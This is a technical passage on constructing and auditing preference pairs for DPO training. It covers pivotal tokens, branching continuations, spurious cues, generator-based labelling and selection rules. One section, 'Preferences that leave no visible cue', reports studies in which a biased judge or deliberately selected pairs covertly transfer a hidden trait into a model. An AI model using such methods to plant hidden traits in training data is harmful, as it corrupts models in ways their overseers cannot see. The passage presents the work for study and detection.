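The next step is to find a better token for the same position. The success rate before a token is the average of the rates after every possible next token, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model chooses "add" with probability 0.5, "divide" with probability 0.4, and one of the remaining tokens with probability 0.1, and these lead to a correct answer 10%, 90%, and 70% of the time. The average is then 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.48, as in the table. The new pair's prompt is the question followed by "The discount was 20%, so". The chosen completion is the single token "divide" and the rejected one is "add". Abdin and colleagues take both tokens from continuations they have already sampled. They keep only questions that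 the model answers correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy and very hard ones.

The recursive search can miss pivotal tokens because it judges a segment only by its two ends. If the word "discount" had cut the success rate to 0.20 and the next word had restored it, the search would still have discarded the first four tokens. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the search finds every pivotal token only if the success rate moves in nearly one direction. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 continuations after every token of 1,610 solutions by seven models and found 709 tokens at which the success rate dropped sharply, which they call cliff tokens. Comparing the rate only at every fourth token caught 41% of these. The recursive search doesn't space its checks evenly, so this figure doesn't apply to it directly, but it could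 plausibly miss a large share too. However, the exhaustive search took 4,047 GPU-hours, or about two and a half per solution, and a dataset builder may prefer to miss many tokens rather than use that much compute.

Sampling noise can cause the opposite error, flagging a token that makes no difference. With 64 continuations on each side and success rates near one half, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09, so it will sometimes exceed a fixed threshold of 0.2 by chance. The resulting pair labels one of two equally good tokens as better. Ko and colleagues require a drop of 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors, which is between 0.18 and 0.24 depending on the rates.

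### What single-token pairs added to Phi-4

Phi-4 went through supervised fine-tuning and then two rounds of DPO. The first round used about 250,000 pairs, nearly all from pivotal token search. More than half came from multiple-choice questions, and most of the rest from mathematics and programming. The second round used about 840,000 full-length pairs. Phi-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo generated the answers, and GPT-4o labeled them. Between 1% and 5% of the data in each round was other material meant to improve safety and reduce invented facts. Abdin and colleagues tested the model after each stage and also trained a version without the single-token pairs.

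| Benchmark | Supervised tuning only | Single-token pairs | Full-length pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |

The single-token pairs account for nearly all of the gain on MATH, while the two kinds of pair complement each other on GPQA and ArenaHard. On GPQA, the single-token pairs' 1.2-point advantage over full-length pairs amounts to only two or three of the test's 198 questions. A GPT-4 model judges the ArenaHard answers, so training on GPT-4o's labels may have partly taught Phi-4 what such models rate highly.

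The two kinds of pairs differed most on DROP, where single-token pairs raised the score by 3.3 points and full-length pairs lowered it by 11. Abdin and colleagues consider DROP's automatic scoring misleading for Phi-4. The full-length pairs may have changed how the model phrases its answers more than how well it understands what it reads, but that would still be a side effect that the single-token pairs avoided.

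The ablation shows that single-token pairs were useful in this training recipe. It can't show that their length was the reason, because the two sets also differed in their questions, their size, and where their answers and labels came from.

### Reasoning or a choice of words

In the jacket example, the rejected token begins a mistake, but often it doesn't. One of the Phi-4 pairs comes from an equation with fractions, where the model can either cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but the model reached the right answer more reliably by cross-multiplying. In a physics question, the preferred token after "Given" was "the" and the rejected one was "that", and neither is an error.

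Ko and colleagues found the same in a solution by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one cliff token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one, but the arithmetic error was at neither. The model then wrote "But wait", corrected itself and finished with the right answer. About a third of solutions that contained a cliff token ended correctly.

A pivotal token therefore often reflects a habit that helps or hurts one particular model, and pairs built from that model's habits may not fit another. Ko and colleagues checked this by giving the larger Qwen3-8B the beginnings of solutions by Qwen3-0.6B. At all 37 positions where the small model had been almost certain of a cliff token, the larger one favoured the same token. At 24 of the 52 positions where the small model had favoured the cliff token with less certainty, the larger one favoured a different token. So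 it is better to search for pivotal tokens with the model that will be trained.

The positions that transfer best between models are also the least useful for training. When Ko and colleagues trained on cliff tokens with a probability above 99%, the average probability of such tokens fell by at most 0.06 percentage points, compared with up to 4.99 points at less certain positions. The arithmetic of a single-token pair may explain this. Suppose training raises the chosen token's raw score by 1 and lowers the rejected token's by 1. If the rejected token began at 50% and the chosen one at 30%, the rejected one falls to 15%. If they began at 99.5% and 0.1%, it falls only to 98.2%. The margin grows by 2 and the loss improves equally in both cases, but the model's behaviour changes much less in the second. Drawing both tokens from actual samples, as the Phi-4 search does, avoids most positions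 where the rejected token is nearly certain.

A model's uncertainty alone is a poor guide to where a pair should differ. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that a model may be undecided between near-synonyms such as "company" and "company's", so it treats uncertain positions only as candidates and tests them by swapping the token and sampling continuations. A token's influence on the text isn't enough either, since *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the first word of an answer steers what follows but is only weakly related to whether the answer is correct. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), the most frequent branching tokens on competition problems were variables, digits and operators, and 83% of the branching points on one test came in the middle of a key reasoning step or just after it. Such steps are a sensible place to look, but without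 measuring how often the continuations succeed, a pair built there may still teach only wording.

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) used single-token pairs to teach language models not to overuse certain words and phrases in fiction. Gemma-3-12B, for example, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. Whenever the model began a phrase from a list of such patterns, Paech and colleagues kept the text before it as the shared beginning, marked the phrase's first token as rejected, and marked plausible alternatives as chosen. These pairs have the same form as Phi-4's. The DPO loss treats a token rejected for being a cliché the same way as one rejected for spoiling an answer, so any connection with reasoning has to come from how the builder selected the tokens.

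Their results also show that a one-token difference doesn't guarantee a small change to the model. With a list of 8,000 patterns, DPO made the patterns 81% less frequent, but the score for long stories fell from 51.3 to 26.9 and vocabulary variety fell by 26%. A loss designed for these pairs made the patterns 83% less frequent, left the story score at 52.3 and reduced variety by 5%. It stops widening the chosen tokens' lead once that lead reaches a set amount, and it keeps the raw scores of all other tokens close to the reference model's. DPO does neither, and in a single-token pair the whole margin has to come from one position. The probability taken from the rejected token can also go to an unintended token. In an experiment described in a later section, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make "Yes" more likely.

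Pairs chosen by success rate seem to teach more than wording. Ko and colleagues made their pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the trained models also improved on MATH500, which contains harder problems of a different kind. The models probably learned to choose methods that they can carry out. The success rate can drop sharply only if the model sometimes succeeds, so the search can't find pairs for problems beyond the model's ability. In 30 wrong solutions by Llama-3.2-1B to problems from AIME, a difficult competition, the success rate stayed below 0.05 throughout, and there was no cliff token.

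### Pairs that branch into longer continuations

Many preferences concern something longer than a token, such as the next step of a proof, an action or a final answer. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes several methods that keep the earlier reasoning fixed and pair a correct next step with an incorrect one. Step-DPO and SCDPO use language models to generate both steps. CPO and MCTS-DPO search a tree of possible steps and pair those the search selected with those it did not.

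The same idea works for software agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes an agent that fills in web forms while a checker passes or fails each action. If two attempts reach the same page and one sets a priority field to "High", as the task requires, while the other sets it to "Low", those two actions form the pair. Labelling the whole attempts would mark every earlier click in the failed one as bad, including the correct ones. However, the builder needs two attempts that happen to reach the same state and then take different actions.

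Pairs can also differ only in the final answer. *AudioLens* (2026) trains a model to sort speech recordings into groups, with the correct grouping as the chosen completion and a wrong grouping sampled from the model as the rejected one. The rejected grouping must be parseable and include every recording exactly once, so that a broken format doesn't distinguish the two completions. The selection favours near misses, such as two groups merged into one, and balances the kinds of error. The order of the groups still needs to be checked in such pairs, because if the correct answers follow a standard order and the sampled ones don't, order becomes a spurious feature.

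*Think Less, Locally* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on branching. Its method, LoCo, trains a reasoning model to stop deliberating once it has enough to answer. LoCo looks for paragraph breaks where the model's confidence is low and has just changed sharply, and uses a stronger model to confirm that the next paragraph only repeats earlier reasoning. It keeps the reasoning up to that break fixed and has the model write eight new continuations. The shortest correct one becomes the chosen completion if it is at least 300 tokens shorter than the original continuation, which becomes the rejected one.

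Yuan and colleagues compared these pairs with several alternatives. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| Pairs used for training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50.8% | 13,493 |
| shortest and longest correct answers, no shared beginning | 54.2% | 12,002 |
| branches at detected points (LoCo) | 54.2% | 7,364 |
| branches at random points with similar positions | 50.0% | 7,576 |
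| branches at detected points, chosen side by GPT-5.4 | 52.9% | 9,204 |

Training on LoCo's pairs, which branch from a frozen beginning, shortened the output by 45%, while training on pairs of complete answers shortened it by 11%. Accuracy was the same. LoCo could supply up to three pairs per question, compared with one pair of complete answers, so the amount of data may explain part of the gap.

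There is weaker evidence that the branching point has to be chosen carefully. Branching at random points shortened the output almost as much as LoCo did, which suggests that the model mainly learned to finish sooner rather than to detect when it was done. LoCo was 1.9 to 4.6 points more accurate than random branching on all three benchmarks, but on the two AIME tests the reported spreads are about as large as the differences. In the last row, the model learned less from GPT-5.4's continuations than from its own, even though GPT-5.4's were correct and shorter. This agrees with the earlier results on edited pairs, where the source of the text had a separate effect.

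Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, use "pivot" differently, to mean a checkpoint that every correct solution has to pass. They sample several correct solutions and have a specially tuned copy of the model merge them into one short solution built around the shared checkpoints. The merged solution is marked as chosen and the other correct solutions as rejected. Models trained this way did better than several self-training baselines on logic, medical and mathematics questions. Cho and colleagues argue that the chosen and rejected solutions differ mainly at the checkpoints, so training concentrates there. But these pairs have little in common with pairs that differ in one token. The short solution is a rewrite, so it may diverge from the others within a few words, after which their terms in the loss no longer cancel. It is also shorter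 and written by the tuned copy, so the gains could reflect a preference for brevity or for that copy's style as much as for the checkpoints.

### Training on the branching token or on everything after it

After two continuations diverge, every later token adds a term to the DPO loss, whether or not it matters for the preference. If each continuation has 200 tokens, the branching token contributes only one of the 200 terms on each side. Fodeh and colleagues call this effect gradient dilution.

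Abdin and colleagues also object that DPO gives unlikely tokens in a chosen answer the strongest push upwards, because the push on a token's raw score is proportional to one minus its probability. One correct solution by GPT-4o contained a token with a probability of 0.12 that reduced the chance of success. If the whole solution were the chosen completion, DPO would strongly encourage that token.

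Training on pairs of complete solutions may teach a model little about correctness. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) sampled right and wrong mathematics solutions from one model and trained another on each of the four combinations of chosen and rejected solutions, including pairs with the wrong solution marked as chosen. Every combination improved the model's score, and the best was only 1.1 points ahead of the worst.

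Ko and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for school mathematics on single tokens and on full-length pairs. The table includes cDPO, which trains on complete solutions but weights each token by an estimate of how much it contributed to failure.

| Training | GSM8K | GSM1K | MATH500 | Tokens with a direct update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.2 | 78.2 | 48.1 | none |
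| DPO on full-length pairs | 83.2 | 78.4 | 47.6 | 1,952,191 |
| cDPO | 84.7 | 81.7 | 49.1 | 3,232,251 |
| single tokens, all cliffs | 84.5 | 79.8 | 50.5 | 39,708 |
| single tokens, near-certain cliffs only | 82.1 | 78.1 | 48.5 | 5,618 |

Training on single tokens did better than plain DPO on all three tests with about 2% as many trained tokens, although finding those tokens takes more compute than the training could save. But cDPO matched or beat this method on the two easier tests, so the later tokens can be useful if the loss weights them sensibly. Among the token-level methods that Lai and colleagues survey, OTPO weights the tokens, while ConfPO trains on only a few selected ones. Selection is probably riskier, because a token wrongly left out gets no direct training.

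None of these experiments compared training on the branching token alone with training on the full continuations from the same branching points. Until one does, the choice between them has to depend on the kind of difference being taught. A single token is enough if the model continues well after the right token, as with "divide" in the jacket problem. Training on one token also removes any difference in length. But it can't teach a better explanation or a correct list of groups, because the tokens that make up the improvement get no direct training.

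The first differing token doesn't always capture the whole difference. For example, "catatonic" may begin with the token "cat", and training against that token also makes every other word that starts with it less likely in the same context. Comparing whole continuations avoids these problems and lets the builder check the actual text and label a pair by whether the final answer is correct, without drawing dozens of samples per position. But every other difference between the continuations then also affects the loss.

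### When the only difference is at the end

In ordinary preference data, much of the useful difference comes early. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both completions of every pair to the same fraction of their length before training. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward models on three datasets and measured how often the models preferred the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the Skywork dataset and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, which was 21.45% before training.

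| Part of each completion kept | Reward model, Skywork | Reward model, UltraFeedback | Reward model, RLHFlow | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 75.85% | 73.91% | 65.96% | 24.90% |
| first 50% | 75.88% | 73.27% | 72.16% | 25.19% |
| first 40% | 76.35% | 71.94% | 69.71% | 24.85% |
| first 33% | 70.00% | 70.18% | 62.44% | 23.51% |
| first 25% | 69.92% | 63.55% | 55.62% | 21.13% |

Discarding the second half of every completion did almost no harm overall, and it helped on one dataset. When only the first quarter was kept, DPO no longer improved the model. The effect of truncation also varied by task. Removing the second half of the Skywork completions lowered the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat from 81% to 73% but raised its accuracy on reasoning from 70% to 78%.

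In these datasets the completions differ almost from the first word, so the first half usually contains enough evidence to tell which one is better. But if two 200-token answers differ only in their last 20 tokens, keeping the first half leaves two identical texts. The margin then stays at 0 and the loss at 0.693, so the model learns nothing from the pair. The truncation results therefore show where the signal is in ordinary datasets. They don't show that endings are unimportant, or how well a model learns from a pair that differs only in the closing sentence.

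Training software often cuts completions at a maximum length, which would silently remove the difference from a long pair that differs only in its ending. Discarding pairs that exceed the limit, as Yuan and colleagues do, is safer. A reward model trained on ordinary data may also have learned to judge answers mostly by their first half, so a builder using one to check the labels of changed-ending pairs should first test it on a few pairs with known labels. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data may improve benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people value.

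Qi and colleagues compared a DPO-trained model with its reference model token by token and found that the two differed most at the start of an answer and progressively less after that. If a dataset mixes many ordinary pairs with a few that differ only in their endings, the ordinary pairs will probably determine most of what the model learns about beginning an answer. The trained model may then write beginnings unlike the frozen ones in the dataset, so the endings it was trained on may rarely follow what it writes. Sampling the frozen beginnings from the current model, and attaching the same kind of ending to many different beginnings, should reduce this mismatch.

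If the chosen answer stops after its last useful sentence and the rejected one goes on to offer more help, they first differ where one has the end token and the other has the first word of the offer. Training on this pair teaches the model to stop there. Reversing the labels, or using a cut-off text as the chosen answer, can teach the model not to stop.

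## Checking the pairs for shortcuts before training

A spurious feature can become a shortcut only if it helps predict which completion was chosen, and a builder can measure that before training. To audit the pairs, the builder first lists what differs between the completions apart from the intended feature, then compares lengths, formatting and frequent words, and measures how well each of these cues predicts the label by itself. The builder then repeats the measurements within each kind of prompt and has people read a sample of the pairs.

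### From a list of differences to a number for each cue

The list should begin with which model wrote each text, under which instructions, and who edited it. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes 465 preference pairs about safety. In 346 of them, only the rejected response came from a model with a guardrail instruction, and in 75 only the chosen one did. Always picking the response produced without that instruction would match 82% of the labels in these 421 pairs without reading the text. A model in training doesn't receive the instruction, but it can learn from any wording that the instruction tends to produce.

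Next, the builder counts features of the completions, such as length in tokens, headings, bullet points, bold type, negations, hedges such as "perhaps", opening and closing words, and any word that is much more frequent in either the chosen or the rejected completions. To measure how well a yes-or-no cue predicts the label, the builder counts the pairs in which only the chosen completion has it, adds half of the pairs in which both or neither have it, and divides by the total number of pairs. For a quantity such as length, the builder instead counts the pairs in which the chosen completion has more of it, adds half of the pairs with equal amounts, and divides by the same total. A result of 0.5 means the cue alone doesn't predict the label. A result near 0 is as worrying as one near 1, because the cue then marks the rejected completion.

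Several weak cues can add up, so it is worth training a small classifier on all of them together. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, did this for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 790 questions, each with a true and a false answer. They fitted a logistic regression to six features of each answer, covering negation, hedging, length and variety of vocabulary, and did not give it the question. They kept both answers to a question in the same cross-validation fold, so they never tested the classifier on one answer after training it on the other. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, and 62.5% when they left out the number of negations.

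On HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with invented ones, a classifier using the same six features had an AUC of 0.973. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random invented one, so 0.5 is chance. The invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3.

A cue that predicts the label isn't necessarily spurious. Namjoo and colleagues point out that true answers in TruthfulQA often have to deny something because the questions are about common misconceptions. The builder has to decide whether the trained model should still follow the cue on prompts where it doesn't coincide with the intended feature. Removing the worst pairs is possible, but Namjoo and colleagues had to discard 314 of the 790 TruthfulQA pairs to bring the AUC down from 0.715 to 0.528.

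A language model can help find cues that nobody thought to count. The builder withholds the information that decides the right answer and asks the model to choose. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, includes such a test. A Qwen model received a request and four replies, but neither the user's preference nor the situation. The builders dropped an item if the model picked the reply that followed the preference in at least two of three tries. The test doesn't help with the Canberra pair, because one completion is false whatever the prompt.

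*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tests this kind of audit by planting cues. One criterion appeared to measure quality but depended on a planted token. Its AUC for predicting the label was 0.70 overall but 0.50 among items matched on that token, while two criteria for genuine quality kept AUCs of about 0.59 and 0.62. A builder can use the same comparison to check whether the intended feature still predicts the label among pairs whose two responses are equally long.

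The statistical tests did less well on cues that no one had planted. They flagged none of 112 quality criteria, so false alarms were rare, but they also flagged only 6 of the 68 nuisance criteria, which a blind review of what each criterion measured classed as incidental. Readers should therefore check pairs as well. They should see each pair without its label and in random order, guess which completion is the chosen one, and write down what they based the guess on. A random sample of 100 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects 3% of the dataset.

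### Cues from two fixed generators

Many datasets take every chosen completion from one model and every rejected completion from another. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how strongly a single habit then predicts the label. Suppose the model behind the chosen side uses bullet points in a share p of its answers and the model behind the rejected side in a share q. If the two models answer independently,

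accuracy = 1/2 + |p − q|/2

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, the chosen completion alone has bullet points in 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the pairs. Both or neither have them in 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, where a guess is right half the time and adds 0.19. The accuracy is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75, which matches the formula. Collecting more pairs doesn't lower it, because the two models use bullet points at the same rates however many prompts they answer.

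The formula also shows why each kind of prompt needs its own measurement. Suppose half of the prompts are mathematics problems and half are chat, and the two models have opposite tendencies in the two domains.

| Prompts | Chosen completions with bullet points | Rejected completions with bullet points | Accuracy of the rule "bullet points mean chosen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
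| chat | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| all | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The trained model receives the prompt, so it can learn to use bullet points in mathematics and avoid them in chat. This rule matches the label in 75% of pairs, even though the cue looks harmless over the whole dataset. Curci and colleagues note that many stylistic habits are specific to a domain, such as the box that some models draw around a final answer in mathematics.

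Splitting the data into small groups produces false alarms. In a group of 100 pairs, a cue that differs in every pair but is unrelated to the label will still reach 0.6 or fall to 0.4 about one time in twenty. A builder who tests 50 cues in ten such groups should expect 25 to 30 of these results by chance and check them on fresh pairs.

### Labelling pairs by model size

Datasets whose answers come from two fixed models are attractive because nobody has to judge the answers. If one model is generally better, the builder can mark all its answers as chosen. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that the difference in quality within a pair, the delta, is enough to learn from, even if both answers are worse than the trained model's own.

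Their main experiment supports this. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote the chosen answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, with answers from far larger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0. The same method raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original data. GPT-4o preferred the larger Qwen model's answer in 80.5% of pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave Tülu a slightly lower average of 62.9.

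Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Gains grew with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on the datasets that paired the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made Tülu worse than it was before training.

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs that differed only in style. The chosen answers had three bold section headings and the rejected ones had two. The model wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training and 81.1 afterwards, turning nearly every word into a heading. It wrote 1.1 when the labels were reversed and 6.1 when both answers in each pair had three headings. Geng and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can move beyond its examples. It is also evidence that DPO can exaggerate a difference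 in style as readily as one in quality, and answers from a larger and a smaller model usually differ in both.

Curci and colleagues tested how much this matters. They started from the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B, which has completions from many models and labels from a language-model judge. They kept the prompts but replaced the completions with new ones from two models of the same family, and always labeled the larger model's completion as preferred. They trained with a version of DPO that averages over each completion's tokens. The table gives the change in average score across seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

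| Model in training | Original data | Qwen3-4B chosen over Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | −0.71 |
| Aya-23-8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |

The original data did better for all six models. Tuning may explain part of this, since high learning rates often damaged the models trained on data from two generators, and Curci and colleagues added lower rates to their search only after the initial runs. For OLMo2-1B, the model the prompts were meant for, the original data raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Data from five generator pairs changed it by −0.14 points on average, with a range of −0.88 to +0.67.

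Reward accuracy during training was also about 27 points higher with two fixed generators than with the original data. This is the share of pairs in which the chosen completion has gained more probability relative to the reference model than the rejected one. The models separated the pairs better but did worse on the benchmarks, which Curci and colleagues take as a sign that they were exploiting patterns in the generators' outputs. Reward accuracy alone can't establish this, because the original pairs could be harder to fit even if no model used a shortcut. A judge makes errors, and the original pairs may also have been closer in quality.

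Length is an obvious shortcut to check, but it can't fully explain the changes in OLMo2-1B's average. The chosen completion was longer in 81% to 87% of the pairs from Qwen3 and Gemma2 models, compared with 55% in the original data. In the two sets of OLMo2 pairs, it was longer in only 48% and 44% of pairs, yet training on these sets lowered the average by 0.88 and 0.44 points, while the two Qwen3 sets raised it slightly.

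Curci and colleagues then looked at formatting on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They recorded 11 features of each completion, such as bold text, bullet points, boxed answers and the number of LaTeX symbols, and left out length and content. A logistic regression on these features separated chosen from rejected completions with an AUC of 0.83 for one pair of OLMo2 generators and 1.00 for another pair of generators, which they picked as an extreme case.

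A shortcut was clearly available, but the models may not have used it. The direct test would be to equalise the formatting and train again, but Curci and colleagues considered this impractical for such a varied dataset. Instead, they used more generators, sorting nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and drawing each pair from two different tiers, again without a judge.

| Model in training | Average of five generator pairs | Best generator pair | Nine generators | Original data |
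|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +1.64 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using nine generators gave better results than the average pair of generators for three of the four models, but better results than the best pair for only two. Much of the gain was in following instructions. Qwen1.5-4B improved by 9.11 points on the instruction-following benchmark but lost 3.11 on GSM8K. The success may have been partial partly because the three top-tier generators wrote only chosen completions and the three bottom-tier generators wrote only rejected ones, so traits of their writing still predicted the label.

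The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used different trained models and generator pairs. Tülu's gains included 11.4 points on MATH, which are unlikely to come from formatting alone. Geng and colleagues also proved, for logistic regression, that learning from two weak generators works if the useful signal outweighs the part of the difference between the generators that lines up with the trained model's existing errors. That part is almost always small when there are many dimensions and the generators are arbitrary. But two models from one family have fixed patterns that recur in thousands of pairs, and Curci and colleagues object that such patterns don't behave like random errors. Labelling pairs by model size can evidently work, but the builder has to check each generator pair separately.

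### The same audit on minimal pairs

The two completions of a minimal pair are far from independent. The formula still gives the right accuracy, but that accuracy is less informative than it would be for independent completions. For example, if a cue appears in 53% of chosen completions and 50% of rejected ones, its accuracy is 0.515.

| How the builder made the pairs | Pairs in which the cue differs | Share of those with the cue on the chosen side |
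|---|---|---|
| independent answers | 50% | 53% |
| copies with an edit | possibly only 3% | 100% |

With independent answers, the cue tells us almost nothing about which answer was chosen, even in pairs where it differs. In the edited copies it rarely differs, but when it does, it always marks the chosen answer. If the cue were the only feature in the simplified model of weighted features, training on the independent answers would settle on a weight of about 0.12. With the edited copies, the weight would keep growing for as long as training continued, because no pair would lower it. An audit of minimal pairs should therefore report both how often a cue differs and how consistently it then marks the chosen answer.

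Most of the usual cues are the same in both completions, so the ones that remain come from the edit. An editor following a single instruction tends to make the same kind of change each time. If the editor removes flattery by deleting an opening compliment, the chosen completion is shorter in every pair and never starts with "Great question". In the image pairs described earlier, the correctly spelled word was always in the left panel, a similar cue that comparing the words would not reveal.

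The most useful count is how often each token appears in only the chosen or only the rejected response of a pair, totaled separately for each side across the dataset. The builder can repeat this count for each type of edit, such as deletions and changed numbers, because opposite cues from different edit types can cancel in the overall totals, as they can between mathematics and chat.

For minimal pairs, the classifier's inputs should also change, to the differences between the two completions' features. The classifier that Namjoo and colleagues used scores each text separately. If answers range from 20 to 300 words and the chosen one is always exactly one word longer, such a classifier will do barely better than chance, while comparing lengths within each pair will always identify the chosen answer. One of their more encouraging results was that VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset made with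 small contrasting revisions, had some of the weakest surface cues of the 14 benchmarks they checked. Revision probably removes many cues, but scoring texts separately could have missed a small, consistent one.

*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) points out that a model may favour the correct sentence because its distinctive word is more frequent or more probable in any context. When a pair differs by only one word, the builder can check for this by comparing the reference model's probabilities for the two words in a few neutral sentences. In the Canberra pair, the chosen word is the less common one. If the same were true of most pairs in a dataset of capitals, "prefer the less common name" would fit the labels almost as well as "prefer the true capital".

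### The rule for selecting pairs changes what they contrast

Dataset builders often generate more candidates than they need and keep only some pairs. The audit should come after this selection, because the selection rule affects which properties separate chosen from rejected completions. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) provide direct evidence of this in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, because they changed the rule while keeping the candidates fixed.

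In their task, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model designs engine parts. A design succeeds if it is feasible (it can be printed and fits the available space) and its mass is close to a target. The model wrote 16 designs for each of 1,000 requirements, and a learned critic scored every design for feasibility and for mass. Each rule ranked the 16 designs and paired the top four with the bottom four. In the table, the feasibility contrast is the share of feasible designs among the chosen minus the share among the rejected. The mass contrast is how much closer the chosen designs came to the target than the rejected ones, on a logarithmic scale.

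| Rule for ranking the designs | Feasibility contrast | Mass contrast | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum of the two scores | 0.64 | 0.11 | 13.4% |
| feasibility threshold first, then mass | 0.48 | 0.63 | 31.1% |
| feasibility score × 0.005, plus mass score | 0.13 | 0.82 | 25.8% |
| feasibility score × 0.1, plus mass score | 0.48 | 0.52 | 31.2% |

Before training, 2.6% of designs succeeded. When the critic's feasibility and mass scores were simply added, feasibility dominated the ranking because its scores were spread about ten times as widely, so the pairs taught little about mass. A weight of 0.005 worked best for picking a single good design out of 16, but it produced worse pairs than a weight of 0.1.

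The threshold rule and the weight of 0.1 shared only 15% of their pairs but trained equally good models, which suggests that the balance of the two contrasts mattered more than the particular pairs. But when Cieślak and Łubiński chose the weight automatically by balancing the contrasts, in a preregistered test on another task, processing heart signals, the result did not match the threshold rule for any of three model families. Still, the contrasts take little compute to calculate and would have revealed the weakness of the plain sum before training. Any ranking rule needs the same check, including DCRM, which favours pairs with a large quality gap and a small distance.

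### Preferences that leave no visible cue

A biased judge can influence a model through pairs that look unobjectionable to a reader. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a model continue sequences of numbers and told another copy of it, the judge, to love a certain animal. They marked as chosen the continuation that this instruction made relatively more probable. Training on these pairs shifted the first copy's stated favourite animal towards the judge's, though the effect was uneven across the three animals they tried and weakest for pandas. The effect also depended on access to the judge's probabilities, and they did only preliminary work on judges that state their verdicts in words.

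*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) covers a related method that selects pairs from an existing preference dataset to carry a trait. The pairs appear unrelated to the trait, but DPO on them strengthened it compared with training on a random subset, including in models from other families. The paper's own method searches for a prompt that could explain the data, and it recovered prompts that reflect the hidden trait. A dataset builder might therefore be able to detect such a trait without knowing in advance what to look for.

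In both cases the researchers deliberately selected pairs to carry a preference, so the results don't show how often ordinary feedback carries one by accident. Minimal pairs are probably less prone to this effect when the edit determines the label, because the judge doesn't choose the preferred completion. The judge can still influence the dataset if it filters the pairs.

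## Why a by-product of the edit gets learned, and how to balance it out

An audit may show that an editor who repairs wrong answers also makes almost every one a sentence longer. Training on these pairs can then teach a model to prefer longer answers, even though the labels are right and correctness explains them as well as length does. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya et al., ICML 2026) works out when this happens and tests a remedy that adds ties to the data.

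### The weights on which training settles

The theory uses the simplified model of weighted features described earlier. Moya and colleagues assume that changing a spurious feature alone never changes which completion people prefer. Any weight on a spurious feature therefore comes from how features occur together in the data, not from biased judges.

For one pair, let d be the list of feature differences, chosen minus rejected, and let w be the changes in the weights since the reference model. The margin m is the sum of each weight change times its feature difference, and the DPO gradient for the pair is −β × σ(−β × m) × d. While β × m is small, σ(−β × m) is close to 1/2 − β × m/4. Substituting this straight line for the curve, averaging over all pairs and setting the gradient to zero gives

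S w = (2/β) × (average of d)

Here S is the second-moment matrix. Its entry for two features is the average, over all pairs, of the product of their differences.

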